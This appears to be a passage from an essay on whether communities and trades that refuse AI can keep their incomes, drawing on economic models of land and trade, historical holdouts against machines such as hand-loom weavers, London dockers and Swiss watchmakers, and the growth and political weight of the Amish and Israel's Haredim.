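Proposition 6 applies to workers as a whole, not to those with any particular skill. If a new algorithm automates the last task that a group of workers could do better than computers, their wages can drop immediately, even while total wages rise. The zone keeps the old income only because its members have the old mix of skills. A community of farmers and carpenters, for example, has no surgeons, and translators cannot support themselves by translating only for each other. A profession that refuses AI therefore cannot form such a zone by itself, and most communities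 that refuse it could form only part of one.

The people in the zone would also need equipment. In Restrepo's model, the economy before AGI has no capital, so labour alone produces everything. Real workers use buildings, vehicles and tools, which wear out. People who owned these at the start would have to spend part of their income replacing them, and for those who didn't, part of the 50,000 dollars would go to whoever supplied them.

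Competitive markets matter less to the refusers than to everyone else. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, warn that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power and that workers might then be paid less than the value they add. Wages outside the zone could then fall below 50,000 while the people inside, who pay themselves, kept earning as much as before. The refusers would be better off than many adopters, at least until the owners of AI used their power to take the zone's land or change its laws.

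Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would gain if the starting point were today's partly automated economy instead of one with no automation. Wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert part of people's work. This doubt weakens the case that adopters will do well. It does not affect refusers who could keep today's economy going among themselves, but they would have to reproduce much more than the simple economy in the proof.

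Small groups are most likely to violate the assumption of constant returns to scale. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people are rich because of a worldwide division of labour. Towns and regions specialise, and specialists who work near each other improve their craft faster. These gains far outweigh the cost of transport, so goods travel long distances. When regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly. Hanson mainly criticises futurists who imagine self-sufficient space colonies and factories, but he sees the same mistake in anarchists and greens who want self-sufficient communities. He argues that a small isolated group may become more capable over time but will stay far behind one that trades with the world.

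Hanson gives no estimate of the loss, but a simple calculation suggests how large it could be. Suppose that output per person rises by 5% each time the number of people who trade with one another doubles. A community of 40,000, about the size of the Amish settlement in Holmes County, is a 200,000th of the world's population, so reaching its size means halving the world's population between 17 and 18 times. If the community were cut off from all trade, each member would produce only about 42% as much as someone in the world economy with the same technology. The 5% is invented, but even this modest advantage of size would turn the refusers' relative loss into a large absolute one.

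A community can avoid most of that loss by trading, though this again exposes it to falling prices for whatever it sells to outsiders. Suppose it uses four-fifths of its output itself and sells the rest. If the price of its exports falls by 20%, its income falls by about 4%, while a firm that sells everything it makes loses 20% of its revenue. AI would probably also lower the prices of some goods the community buys, which could offset some or all of its lost income. A group that sells a little and buys a few important things may therefore do better than either a firm or a completely isolated village.

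### Land and the return of scarcity

Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if production depends on another finite resource, because a no-AI zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Land is the obvious example of such a *fixed resource*, which both refusers and adopters need and nobody can readily increase.

Korinek (2024) explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that before the industrial revolution, land was scarce and labour was not. When output rose, population rose with it until the average person again earned barely enough to live. Industrial technology then made labour the scarce factor, and output in advanced countries grew about 20-fold. If machines can do any human work, labour is no longer the scarce factor.

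Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model wages when machines are perfect substitutes for workers. If people can also produce as much as they need of every other input, wages need not fall in the long run, even though labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If production requires a fixed resource such as land or minerals, the growing number of machines increases demand for it. Its price rises, real wages fall, and its owners receive all the gains. Workers can be worse off even if their pay buys as many manufactured goods as before, because more expensive land makes housing more expensive. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, likewise find that scarce resources could slow growth and make the fall in wages worse.

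Refusers who rent their land are directly exposed to this. In Levins's example, an acre of corn earns 300 dollars and costs 200 to farm, leaving 100 for the farmer and the landlord to divide. Farmers bid against each other until the one willing to work for the least, say 20 dollars, offers 80 in rent. If AI cuts an adopter's costs to 160 dollars, he can offer 120 and still keep 20. A refuser who matched that bid would lose 20 dollars an acre, so the adopter gets the land even if the price of corn never falls.

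How much a whole group of tenants would lose depends on how easily they can manage with less land. Suppose its output is

*Y* = *L*^0.7 × *T*^0.3,

where *L* is labour and *T* is land. The tenants rent land up to the point where another acre would add no more than its rent. Under this formula, rent then always takes 30% of output and the tenants keep 70% for their labour. If they produce 100,000 dollars' worth of food, they pay 30,000 and keep 70,000.

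The rent per acre might then double while the price of food stays the same, perhaps because outsiders want the land for houses or data centres. If the tenants kept all their land, they would pay 60,000 dollars in rent and have only 40,000 left. They would do better to give up about 63% of the land and work the rest more intensively. Output and labour income would both fall to 2^(−0.3/0.7), or about 74%, of their old level. The tenants would keep about 52,000 dollars, 26% less than before, although they work just as hard and as well. If the rent rose 10.5-fold, as the price of land did in the 50-year example, their labour income would fall by more than 60%.

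How much tenants lose when rent rises depends on why it rises. Levins quotes Paul Samuelson's remark that land is expensive because corn is expensive. If higher corn prices drive up the rent, tenants also receive more for their harvest and lose less. Groups that refuse AI are most at risk when outsiders want the land for something other than what the groups produce.

Restrepo replies that scarce land does not make people poorer as a whole, because they own the land as well as their labour. Even if wages fall, their total income from wages and land still rises. The proof still holds if each group of workers takes its share of the land into the no-AI zone. Restrepo also expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the rise in their prices.

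This reply helps landowners but not tenants. According to Levins, renters farmed over 40% of American farmland and almost 60% of Iowa's around 2000. From 1951 to 1997, net farm income less than tripled, while the income of landlords who did not farm rose tenfold. Part of that increase presumably came from landlords owning more land. But on corn land in southwestern Minnesota, the farmer's income per acre never exceeded the landlord's from 1983 to 1997. Cochrane came to believe that government price supports would not save farmers from the treadmill, because they would use the money to bid up the price of land. A subsidy for refusers who rent could end up with their landlords in the same way.

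A group that owns its land pays no rent, so it keeps all of the 100,000 dollars' worth of food it produces each year. But by farming the land itself, it gives up the rent outsiders would pay, which was 30,000 dollars a year at first and is 60,000 after the increase. If the rent rises to 10.5 times its original level, outsiders would pay 315,000 dollars a year, more than three times the value of everything the group grows. Its members could stop working and triple their incomes by letting the land, or they could sell it and leave. To stay, they would have to value their way of life more than the extra income. A tax on land could make it impossible to stay even then. If land sells for 20 times its yearly rent, the group's land would be worth 6.3 million dollars, and a yearly tax of 1% would take 63,000 of the 100,000 dollars the group produces.

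Farming communities can also lose ownership of their land without anyone deciding to give up farming. Levins writes that most Midwestern farmers owned their land in the nineteenth century. As technology reduced the number of farmers, their children moved to town but still inherited the land, and many became today's absentee landlords. A community that refuses AI could lose its land in the same way if children who leave inherit an equal share. Even if none leave, a community with large families, such as the Amish, has to buy more land for the next generation at the new price.

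Korinek and Stiglitz consider a ban on such sales in their most speculative scenario, where AI systems act for themselves, multiply and compete with people for land and energy. People could remain secure if the law forbade them to sell the resources they start with, which would create a kind of human reservation. Without such a law, they would be tempted to sell, because AI systems may be more patient and can earn more from the same land, and so would offer a higher price. For resources that get used up, such as energy, people would need a permanent right to a yearly supply. A community that refuses AI could face the same temptation before AI becomes autonomous, because human adopters with enough money can make the same offers. It could protect itself by owning land in common or by giving members the first right to buy, though families who want to sell would lose some freedom.

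### Gains from trade and a living wage

A common reassurance is that people will always have something to sell because of the economist David Ricardo's principle of *comparative advantage*. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each specializes in what it can make while giving up the least other output.

In a simple example, a villager can grow 4 kilos of grain or weave 2 baskets in a day. A robot in the AI economy outside can grow 400 kilos or weave 20 baskets in the same time. The robot is better at both, but for each basket it weaves, it grows 20 kilos less grain. The village is too small to affect outside prices, so a basket sells for 20 kilos of grain. By weaving 2 baskets and selling them instead of growing grain, the villager takes home 40 kilos a day, ten times as much as before.

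Then the robots improve and can weave 400 baskets a day, and the price of a basket falls to 1 kilo of grain. The villager goes back to growing 4 kilos a day. She still gains from trade, since she can buy a basket for 1 kilo instead of giving up 2 kilos to weave it herself. Comparative advantage still holds, but she has lost nearly all of her earlier gain.

If she has meanwhile lost her land, she can only weave, and her 2 baskets buy 2 kilos of grain. Trade still leaves her better off than making baskets that nobody buys, but 2 kilos are not enough if her family needs 3. Renting land would help only if the rent took no more than 1 of the 4 kilos she could grow. Ricardo's principle guarantees that willing trade is better than no trade, given what each side owns, but not that either side owns enough to live on.

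According to Korinek and Stiglitz, people whose work is worth less than the cost of living could end up unemployed if they have no outside support. Employers cannot just pay them the low wage, because workers who cannot afford food and shelter do not stay productive. This danger is less acute in Restrepo's basic model, where cheap computing power makes all goods cheap and wages settle at a positive level. It returns when food and housing depend on scarce land and so do not become cheaper with other goods.

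Restrepo also disputes the idea that comparative advantage would reserve a growing field of essential work for people. Suppose AI did half the essential tasks and people did the other half. AI's half could expand every year while the human half could not, so the economy would soon have too much of the first and too little of the second. It would then become worthwhile to use computers for the human half too, even if they had a greater advantage elsewhere.

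The ceiling on wages might not apply where buyers specifically want a human to do the work. Restrepo thinks that enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best treatment because a machine provides it. Thompson and colleagues counter that people watch sport to see other people struggle and achieve, which no amount of computing power can replace. A refuser who sells this kind of work could see the premium for it grow as adopters become richer. If wealthy clients always spent 1% of their income on handmade furniture, a tenfold rise in their income would bring its makers ten times the revenue, although others might then enter the trade and take a share.

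A society could also keep some jobs human by choice. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, labour could stay scarce and wages keep growing even after AI can do everything. Slowing automation in general could also bring workers large gains, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

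## Historical cases: trades, ports and industries that held out against machines

In the economic models, a refuser's income depends on what it sells and on whether its buyers can go elsewhere. Several trades came under similar pressure when earlier machines arrived, from looms to computers, and the outcomes are known. Few people in these trades refused the machines outright. Some could not have afforded them, some were slow to adopt them, and some held out for a while to get better terms. The trades also lost income, members and influence at different times, sometimes decades apart.

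### Hand-loom weavers

Hand weaving of cotton grew in Britain because spinning machines made yarn cheap. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how cheap yarn created a boom for the families who wove it into cloth, mostly at home. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. The trade was easy to learn and cost little to enter, so the number of hand-loom weavers in Britain rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820.

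Weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. In 1806 the average weaver earned 240 pence (20 shillings) a week, about twice as much as a cotton worker in a factory. By 1820 the average was 99 pence, a fifth less than factory workers earned, and by 1830 it was 75. Prices changed far less, so weavers' real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820. There were still 240,000 weavers in 1831.

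The power loom, a steam-driven factory machine, cannot fully explain the fall in hand-loom weavers' pay. In 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms and 212,000 hand-loom weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson connect the collapse with the spread of power looms in the 1810s, but by their own figures the rate for weaving muslin at Bolton began to fall after 1800, while newcomers were still joining the trade. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, argues that low pay delayed the machine because manufacturers could save little by replacing such cheap labour. The weavers got by on falling pay for about 20 years, and their low pay probably did delay the power loom.

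The delay ended in the 1820s. By the middle of that decade a power loom worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a hand loom, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 of them. At that speed they could weave about three and a half times as much as all 213,000 remaining hand-loom weavers. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833. After loom upkeep and similar costs, the family then had less than 8 shillings left to live on. The number of hand-loom weavers fell to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862, when cotton factories employed 452,000 people.

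Historians disagree about why so many weavers stayed. David Landes thought they were too obstinate to give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline, and Eric Hobsbawm believed that tens of thousands accepted starvation wages because they found industrial life intolerable. If they were right, many weavers chose to refuse factory work. Duncan Bythell, whom Acemoglu and Johnson also quote, points instead to a shortage of other jobs, since factory work in the cotton districts did not expand greatly until the 1820s. Factory owners also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control.

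The timing supports Bythell. The number of weavers fell just as factory jobs became plentiful, which we would not expect if they had mainly objected to factory life. But by then they were also at their poorest, and the historian E. P. Thompson wrote that they resisted the power-loom sheds "until poverty broke down all defences".

Customers had no reason to pay more for hand-woven cotton. An account from 1823, reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook, describes how manufacturers who employed hand weavers admired power-loom cloth and realised that their own workers could not equal it.

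The weavers' numbers did not give them much influence either. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832. In 1819 the authorities forcibly broke up a demonstration in Manchester for political reform, which had drawn perhaps 60,000 people and owed much to the weavers' discontent. In east Lancashire about 40% of the population were hand-loom weavers, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, and in April 1826 they rose in revolt. That year the earnings of a family near Colne fell from 19 shillings a week to 12. By the time Parliament held an inquiry into the weavers' petitions in 1835, more than 50,000 weavers had left the trade.

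### Craft guilds

A guild was an association of people who practised the same craft in a town, usually with a legal right to decide who else could practise it. Its members could therefore keep a new machine out of the whole town, which the cotton weavers could not do. Brewminate's *The Economics of Medieval and Early Modern Guilds* explains that guilds used their legal privileges to earn extra profits and gave part of those profits to the rulers who granted and enforced the privileges.

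A town's rules could not stop customers from buying elsewhere. In the late seventeenth century, the textile makers of Lille, in northern France, faced growing competition from Flemish weavers in the countryside, who belonged to no guild. According to VoxEU's *Unleashing growth*, Lille responded by relaxing its guild rules on training, which let more people into the trade and reduced costs.

In a model by the economists Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente, resistance to new machines depends on the size of the market. Suppose a machine costs 1,000 florins a year and saves one florin on each piece of cloth, and a guild can spend up to 2,000 florins a year on fighting it. A merchant who sells 800 pieces would lose money on the machine, so the guild has nothing to fight. One who sells 2,000 pieces would gain 1,000 florins, too little to overcome the guild. One who sells 10,000 would gain 9,000, enough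 to defeat the guild or pay off its members. Resistance should therefore rise as markets begin to grow and fall once they are large. Data on guilds in 55 Italian cities from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century, reported on VoxEU, show this pattern.

Growth also weakens resistance by giving displaced workers other work. In the west of England, opposition to the scribbling machine, which prepared wool for spinning, ended in 1795 during a trade boom. Cotton workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but not again, because the expanding weaving trade took in anyone who lost work. The hand-loom weavers had no comparable trade to move into when machines later replaced their work.

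### London's docks and the container

London's dockers started from a much stronger position than the weavers. In the mid-1960s British dockers earned about 30% more than the average working man. They had a powerful union, and a national scheme guaranteed them a minimum weekly income. The shipping container threatened that position because a crane could lift a packed steel box off a ship in one movement, while gangs of dockers had to unload the same goods piece by piece. Container ships first came to Britain in 1966. *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017) reports that within ten years containers carried 80% of the trade that could go in them.

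The Port of London built new container berths at Tilbury, downriver from its old docks. In January 1968 a committee of the dockers' union banned its members from working any more of these berths until the employers agreed new terms for the whole port. The employers eventually offered most dockers £33 10s. a week, but in November 1969 the men rejected the offer by 3,090 votes to 2,442. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1969), the employment minister, Barbara Castle, agreed with other members that the dockers feared for their jobs, but she pleaded with the dockers to lift the ban because it was now threatening those jobs itself. Two shipping companies that were to share a Tilbury terminal had moved their Australian trade to Antwerp in March 1969, and by the time of the debate had just decided to make the arrangement more permanent.

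The shipping companies could leave easily because any container port can handle any container. Barram (2020), in *Labour relations and the demise of London's Upper Docks 1940-1981*, explains that conventional cargoes such as frozen meat had needed their own berths. While the ban lasted, the Australian lines also looked at Rotterdam, Felixstowe and Southampton, according to Commercial Motor's *Container shippers may desert Tilbury*.

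The dockers lost no wages, because they refused only the new work and kept doing their old work. They therefore had little immediate reason to give in, even as the port lost trade that might have employed them later. By the time they lifted the ban in spring 1970, a group of companies trading with the Far East had also chosen another port.

The ban may have won the dockers higher pay. Commercial Motor's *24-hour working at Tilbury* (January 1971) reported a new wage of £55 a week at three of the container berths, far above the 1969 offer. Part of the increase paid for night and weekend shifts, so it is hard to say how much came from the ban.

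The ban was probably not the main reason London's old docks closed, the last of them in 1981. Felixstowe had already opened a container terminal in the summer of 1967, as Commercial Motor's *Felixstowe shows its container terminal* reported, and large ships had difficulty reaching the old London docks. Barram also shows that the port was deep in debt, with interest payments taking £5.25 million of its £5.42 million operating profit in 1971. New York's experience suggests that containers would have emptied the old docks anyway. According to INFORMS (2008), the number of days dockers worked in Manhattan fell by 91% in the 12 years to 1975/76, as the port's business moved to former marshland near Newark.

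The dockers fared better than the ports where they worked. Under a 1972 agreement, employers could not force a registered docker into redundancy, and if his employer went out of business, another had to offer him work. El-Sahli and Upward used census records from 1971 to 2011 to compare dockers in England and Wales with similar men in other unskilled jobs. The guarantees protected the dockers' employment until the government abolished the scheme in 1989. Even after that, the dockers did no worse than the other men, though El-Sahli and Upward note in a 2015 summary of the study that unskilled men in general did very badly from the 1970s onwards.

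Dock work still lost over 90% of its jobs between 1961 and 2001. Employers paid many dockers to leave voluntarily, and they made more than 7,200 others redundant in the three years after the scheme ended. Some of the people harmed had not refused anything. The port districts of East London lost some 150,000 jobs between 1966 and 1976, about a fifth of their total. Felixstowe, which was outside the scheme, became the country's largest container port within a few years.

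### American typesetters

The International Typographical Union, which represented American printers, also accepted computer typesetting in return for guaranteed jobs. Its members at newspapers set type on machines that cast each line in hot metal, a skill that took years to learn. In the 1960s and 1970s much of that skill became unnecessary because of computers, which could set pages from text that a reporter or clerk had typed. The union could resist for a while because a newspaper that misses a day never recovers that day's sales. In the winter of 1962–63 its New York branch led a strike, partly over automation, that kept the city's main papers from publishing for 114 days.

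In 1974 the New York branch agreed to let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate as they wished, in return for guaranteed work until retirement for about 1,800 printers. The *Times* set its last edition in hot metal in July 1978. The printers had kept their jobs, but their employers had no reason to train new printers. If the printers' ages were spread evenly over a 40-year career, a branch with no new members would lose half its people to retirement in 20 years.

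The typesetters' national union had around 100,000 members in the 1950s. In 1986 its remaining members voted to merge it into the Communications Workers of America, ending its more than 130 years as a separate union. Its New York members had secured their own incomes but could not bring a new generation into the trade. Unions negotiating over AI now face the same choice between protecting current members and keeping the trade open to new ones. Newspaper readers could not have saved typesetting jobs, because they could not see who or what had set the type.

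### Swiss watches

Mechanical watches met a similar threat and survived, though most of the people who made them lost their jobs. Quartz watches, which keep time by counting the vibrations of a crystal, are cheaper to make and more accurate than mechanical watches, which run on a spring and gears. The Japanese company Seiko put the first quartz wristwatch on sale in December 1969. Swiss engineers had built prototypes by 1967, but most Swiss firms were slow to change. Employment in Swiss watchmaking fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to little more than 30,000 in the mid-1980s.

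The Swiss watch industry first recovered by adopting quartz. The Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch released in 1983, brought in money and restored confidence. Makers of mechanical watches then stopped competing on accuracy and began selling their watches as luxuries, for their craftsmanship and tradition. Mechanical watches are now a minority of the watches Switzerland exports but bring in most of the export revenue.

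Mechanical watchmaking is the clearest case in which the premium for human-made goods grew large enough to cover the cost gap, but this took more than a decade, and by then tens of thousands of workers had lost their jobs. The successful firms kept the old method only where buyers noticed and valued it, and used new technology elsewhere. Several mechanical brands belong to groups that also sell quartz watches, and even expensive makers cut many of their parts on computer-controlled machines.

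### A protected name and a closed country

Hand weaving also survives in the Outer Hebrides of Scotland. Under the Harris Tweed Act of 1993, a maker may sell cloth as Harris Tweed only if islanders wove it by hand at home and the wool was dyed, spun and finished on the islands. The weavers use pedal-driven looms, while mills on the islands spin the wool and finish the cloth by machine.

Anyone may weave tweed more cheaply on a power loom, but the Act forbids them to call it Harris Tweed, so customers who want the hand-woven cloth can be sure of getting it. The Act does not guarantee demand, however. Production fell far below its 1960s peak, and there was another severe slump in the 2000s before the trade recovered. The trade supports only a few hundred weavers, on islands with few other industries.

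Japan's restriction of firearms is the best-known example of a whole country turning away from a technology. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers for the civil wars. After the Tokugawa family took control in 1603, its government limited the manufacture of guns to licensed smiths. From the 1630s it also kept out nearly all European traders. The government and regional lords still kept stocks of guns, and farmers used guns to drive animals from their fields. But armies stopped relying on them, and for two centuries Japanese guns improved very little.

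Japan's restriction on guns did its rulers little harm while they had no armed rivals at home and foreign powers stayed away. But for more than 200 years they had no way of noticing how far behind their weapons had fallen. In 1853 American warships arrived with far better guns, and within a few years Japan had to sign treaties on foreign terms. The Tokugawa government fell in 1868, though its outdated guns were only part of the reason.

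### What separates collapse from survival

The cases differ in four respects that could explain their outcomes.

| Case | Advantage of the new technology | Could customers or rivals bypass the holdouts? | Legal or contractual protection | Did buyers value the old method? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers | Small at first, very large by the mid-1820s | Yes | None | No | Pay collapsed, then the trade disappeared |
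| Craft guilds | Varied | More easily as markets grew | Strong, but local | Seldom | Gave way over centuries |
| London dockers | Very large | Yes | Job guarantees until 1989 | No | Workers kept their jobs for years, old docks closed |
| American typesetters | Very large | Yes, once publishers could automate | Job guarantees until retirement | No | Workers kept their jobs, union merged |
| Swiss watchmakers | Very large | Yes | Little | Yes, some did | Two-thirds of jobs lost, then recovery as a luxury |
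| Harris Tweed weavers | Large | Yes | Protected name | Yes | A small trade survives |
| Tokugawa Japan | Large by 1853 | Not until 1853 | Enforced by the state | Not applicable | Lasted until foreign warships came |

The size of the cost gap does not predict which trades survive. A quartz watch costs a tiny fraction of what a luxury mechanical one does, and a power loom weaves far faster than a pedal loom, yet people still earn a living from mechanical watchmaking and pedal-loom weaving.

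Legal protection mostly affected when the losses came and who bore them. The dockers and the New York printers kept their incomes for years after machines had replaced most of their work, while the weavers, who had no such protection, became destitute. But shipping companies could still use ports other than London, and the printers' guarantees covered only people already in the trade. A rule lasts longer if it covers every place where customers could go. A guild's rules applied only within its territory, and Tokugawa Japan's lasted only as long as foreigners stayed out.

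Where customers can leave, the best predictor of whether an old method survives is whether buyers value how the product is made. Weavers, dockers, typesetters, watchmakers and tweed makers all faced open competition sooner or later, and only the watchmakers and tweed makers still have a substantial trade based on the old method. This fits the condition for surviving in a niche, which is that buyers pay a premium large enough to cover the method's extra cost. Groups whose customers or rivals have no alternative can do without a premium, but their position depends on keeping alternatives blocked.

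A premium for older methods is much easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. In 1975 a Swiss watchmaker could see orders falling, but had little reason to expect that people would one day pay thousands of francs for a less accurate mechanical watch. The method alone does not create the premium, since hand weaving earned no premium in Lancashire cotton but earns one in Hebridean wool. Some of the premium may come from rarity, in which case it appears only after most of the producers have gone, too late for those who went bankrupt.

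### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Seven cases are too few to show which of the four differences matters most, especially as these seven are famous partly because their endings were dramatic. Suppose 100 workshops refuse a machine, 95 of them close within five years and leave no records, and the other five become known for their traditional work. A historian who studied only the workshops with records would wrongly conclude that refusers always survive. The records can also make refusal look worse than it was, because people write about a revolt or a bankruptcy more often than about a village that quietly did without a machine for a century.

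The earlier machines also did narrow tasks. A power loom could weave cloth but not keep accounts or teach, so a weaver's children could look for work it did not threaten. If AI can do most of the jobs that displaced people would move to, refusers will find it harder to leave a failing trade, and so will workers who adopted AI and lost their jobs to it anyway. But a threat to many occupations at once could give refusers more political allies than the hand-loom weavers had.

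AI may also spread faster than power looms or shipping containers did. Britain took about 20 years to go from 2,400 power looms to 100,000, because each had to be built and installed. Containers needed new ships, cranes and deep-water berths. A translation agency can start using AI within a day, so competitors that refuse it may have much less time to find customers who will pay for human work.

Those customers also have to be able to recognise it. Anyone can open a mechanical watch and see the gears, and an inspector can visit a weaver's home to check that the loom has pedals. A finished translation or illustration may give no sign of who or what made it. Tina Julsgaard has complained that some agencies sell machine translation as human work, a problem that watchmakers hardly had. A protected name such as Harris Tweed would help translators only if somebody could check how they worked.

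## Communities that restrict technology: income, membership and political weight

Hand-loom weaving and typesetting ended as trades when newcomers stopped joining them. A religious community, by contrast, gets most of its new members by birth, so whether it shrinks depends mainly on how many children its families have and how many of them stay.

### How membership grows or shrinks

The size of each generation follows from a simple equation:

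next generation = present generation × (children per couple / 2) × retention + converts.

If a community of 1,000 adults has six children per couple, keeps 85% of those children and attracts no converts, its next generation will number 2,550 (1,000 × 3 × 0.85). If couples have 1.6 children, as in many rich countries, the same retention gives a next generation of 680, and after three generations only 314 people are left.

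Without converts, a community avoids shrinking only if the share of children who stay is at least 2 divided by the number of children per couple. With six children per couple, a third must stay, and if half stay, the community grows by half each generation. With 1.6 children per couple, the required share is 125%, so the community shrinks even if nobody leaves.

Converts can make up the difference. The community with small families would need 320 converts per generation, or about 13 a year, to stay at 1,000 members. Benedictine monasteries have survived since the sixth century entirely through recruitment. But the Shakers, a celibate American sect that once had several thousand members, have almost died out.

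### The Amish move from farms to workshops

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America, 32% more than in 2017. The estimate covers every Amish group that travels by horse and buggy, the largest of which is the Old Order Amish. Holmes's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* puts the Amish population at 5,000 in 1900 and 177,910 in 2000.

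The college gives a doubling time of about 20 years, and *How Do I Count Thee?* found similar doubling times for most other measures of Amish growth, including households and congregations. The equation predicts roughly the same doubling time. Steve Nolt, who directs the college's centre for Amish studies, told WYSU (2024) that Amish families have six to seven children on average and that nearly 90% of them join the church. Even with six children and 85% retention, the population doubles in 20 years if parents are on average 27 years older than their children.

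Growth may be slowing, however. The college's estimates since 2017 imply a doubling time of 22 years, and last year's growth of 2.5% would imply 28 years if it continued. A single year's figure is unreliable because the college compiles its estimates from directories, newsletters and local informants. But the college now describes the average family as having "five or more" children, and the equation gives a doubling time of 25 years for exactly five.

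Studies of Holmes County have generally found that the stricter Amish churches keep more of their children than the more permissive New Order churches. This is the opposite of what we would expect if young people left mainly because they wanted more technology. But children in strict churches have less contact with outsiders and learn fewer skills that outside employers want, so they may stay because leaving is hard.

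Rapid growth makes it harder for people who want to farm to get land. Of a couple's six children, about five stay, and if they marry within the church they form 2.55 new couples. One couple can inherit the farm, but the other 1.55 need land elsewhere. If a farm costs $1 million, each farming couple would have to help its children find about $1.55 million, or roughly $52,000 a year if spread over 30 years. The cost rises if outsiders bid up land prices.

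Amish who cannot find farmland can move or take up other work. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the past year, and none of the existing ones dissolved. Elizabethtown College lists fertile land at reasonable prices, nonfarm work and rural isolation among the reasons for founding them. Peaceful Societies (2017) reports that young people from farms around Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, who cannot find land there either leave for less populated places or take jobs and open businesses in nearby towns.

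Running a business exposes the Amish to more pressure to adopt technology than farming did. Michigan Public (2013) reported that the Amish had begun adopting new technology faster, partly because more of them were entrepreneurs. Ben, an Amish man who owned a deli in Lancaster County, kept his accounts with pencil and paper but said he would love to have QuickBooks accounting software. A community that succeeds in keeping its children can therefore become less resistant to technology, because those children need livelihoods that depend more on outside customers.

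Some businesses use technology stripped down for their needs. A manufacturer told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had sold roughly 400 computers a year for 20 years to the Amish and similar "Plain" communities. The machines run free software for office work, design and route planning, but not Windows or Apple's operating system. Buyers lined up for them at a trade fair, though some communities banned them for being too much like ordinary computers. Such compromises make refusal easier, as the fax service did for Daniel, the furniture maker who didn't use email.

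It is hard to say how much income the Amish still lose by refusing technology, because the US census does not collect data on religion and there are no official figures for Amish incomes. The new settlements suggest that the Amish earn enough to house each generation, which makes a large absolute loss unlikely. But even with 43 new settlements in a year, Amish families could still be falling further behind the average American income.

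### Haredi Jews in Israel: more people, lower relative income

The number of Haredi Jews in Israel rose from 750,000 in 2009 to about 1,452,000 in 2025, or 14.3% of the population, according to Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*. Haredi women have 6.5 children on average, down from 7.5 two decades ago, while other Jewish women in Israel have 2.2. The Haredi population grows by about 4.2% a year and so doubles in about 17 years, faster than the Amish population does.

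In 2022 the average Haredi household in Israel had a gross income of 14,816 shekels a month, 61% of the average for other Jewish households. Haredi families are larger, so the gap per person is wider. Net income per head was 4,027 shekels, 48% of the figure for other Jews. About 87% of other Jewish men have jobs, compared with 54% of Haredi men. Over the past decade, the incomes of Haredi men who work have fallen sharply behind those of other men.

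This is a relative loss but probably not an absolute one. The share of Haredi families in poverty has fallen considerably since 2015, to 33% in 2023. Israel's official poverty line rises with the median income, so a falling rate means some of the poorest families have been catching up with the median. The rise in employment among Haredi women, from just over half in 2002 to 81% now, probably explains part of this.

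The group's share of income can also remain steady while its members' incomes fall relative to other people's. The number of Haredim for every 100 non-Haredi Jews rose from about 14 in 2009 to 22 in 2025. That growth alone would have allowed Haredi income per head to fall by a third relative to that of other Jews without reducing the Haredi share of the two groups' combined income.

Restrictions on technology explain little of the income gap. Many Haredi men study religious texts instead of working, and those with jobs work fewer hours and have less vocational training. Among Haredi boys, 16% take any of the national school-leaving exams, compared with 86% of pupils in the other Jewish state schools. The share of Haredi adults who use the internet rose from 28% in 2008 to 69%, yet the men's earnings fell further behind during those years. If going without the internet had been the main cause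 of their low earnings, they should have been catching up. The Haredi case therefore shows that a community can grow despite a large income gap, but it does not show how large a gap refusing technology would cause.

Public money helps the Haredim live with the gap. The number of men studying full time in religious colleges rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023, and Cahaner and Malach think increased state support probably caused this. That support also ended a long rise in Haredi men's employment. Sokol (2025), in *Study*, reports an estimate by the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre, that Haredim made up 14% of working-age people in 2023 but generated 4% of tax revenue. By the same estimate, low Haredi employment would cost the average non-Haredi worker an extra 3,540 shekels in taxes in 2025. Few of those who refuse AI could expect similar support, because the Haredim owe it largely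 to their political influence.

### How seven seats can decide a government

Two parties represent most Haredi voters. United Torah Judaism gets almost all its votes from Haredim of European descent, while Shas appeals more widely to Jews whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa. Together they won 8.2% of the vote in 1992 and 14.1% in 2022.

A small party can have far more influence than its share of the vote suggests. Suppose a parliament of 120 seats has one bloc with 57, another with 56 and a religious party with 7. A government needs 61 votes, so none of them can govern alone but any two can govern together. The religious party is therefore as useful a partner as a bloc eight times its size. It can ask for exemptions or subsidies that matter a great deal to its voters and that either bloc would rather grant than stay in opposition.

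For decades, Shas joined most governments of the left and the right in return for ministries and policy promises, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli ultra-Orthodox party thuds from kingmakers to election losers* (2026). But many of its voters were not Haredi, and they left it in the election of 27 October 2026 over its alliance with the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Shas fell from 11 seats to 6. United Torah Judaism won 7, according to Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026). The two parties now have 13 of the 120 seats, or 11%, although the Haredi population is larger than ever.

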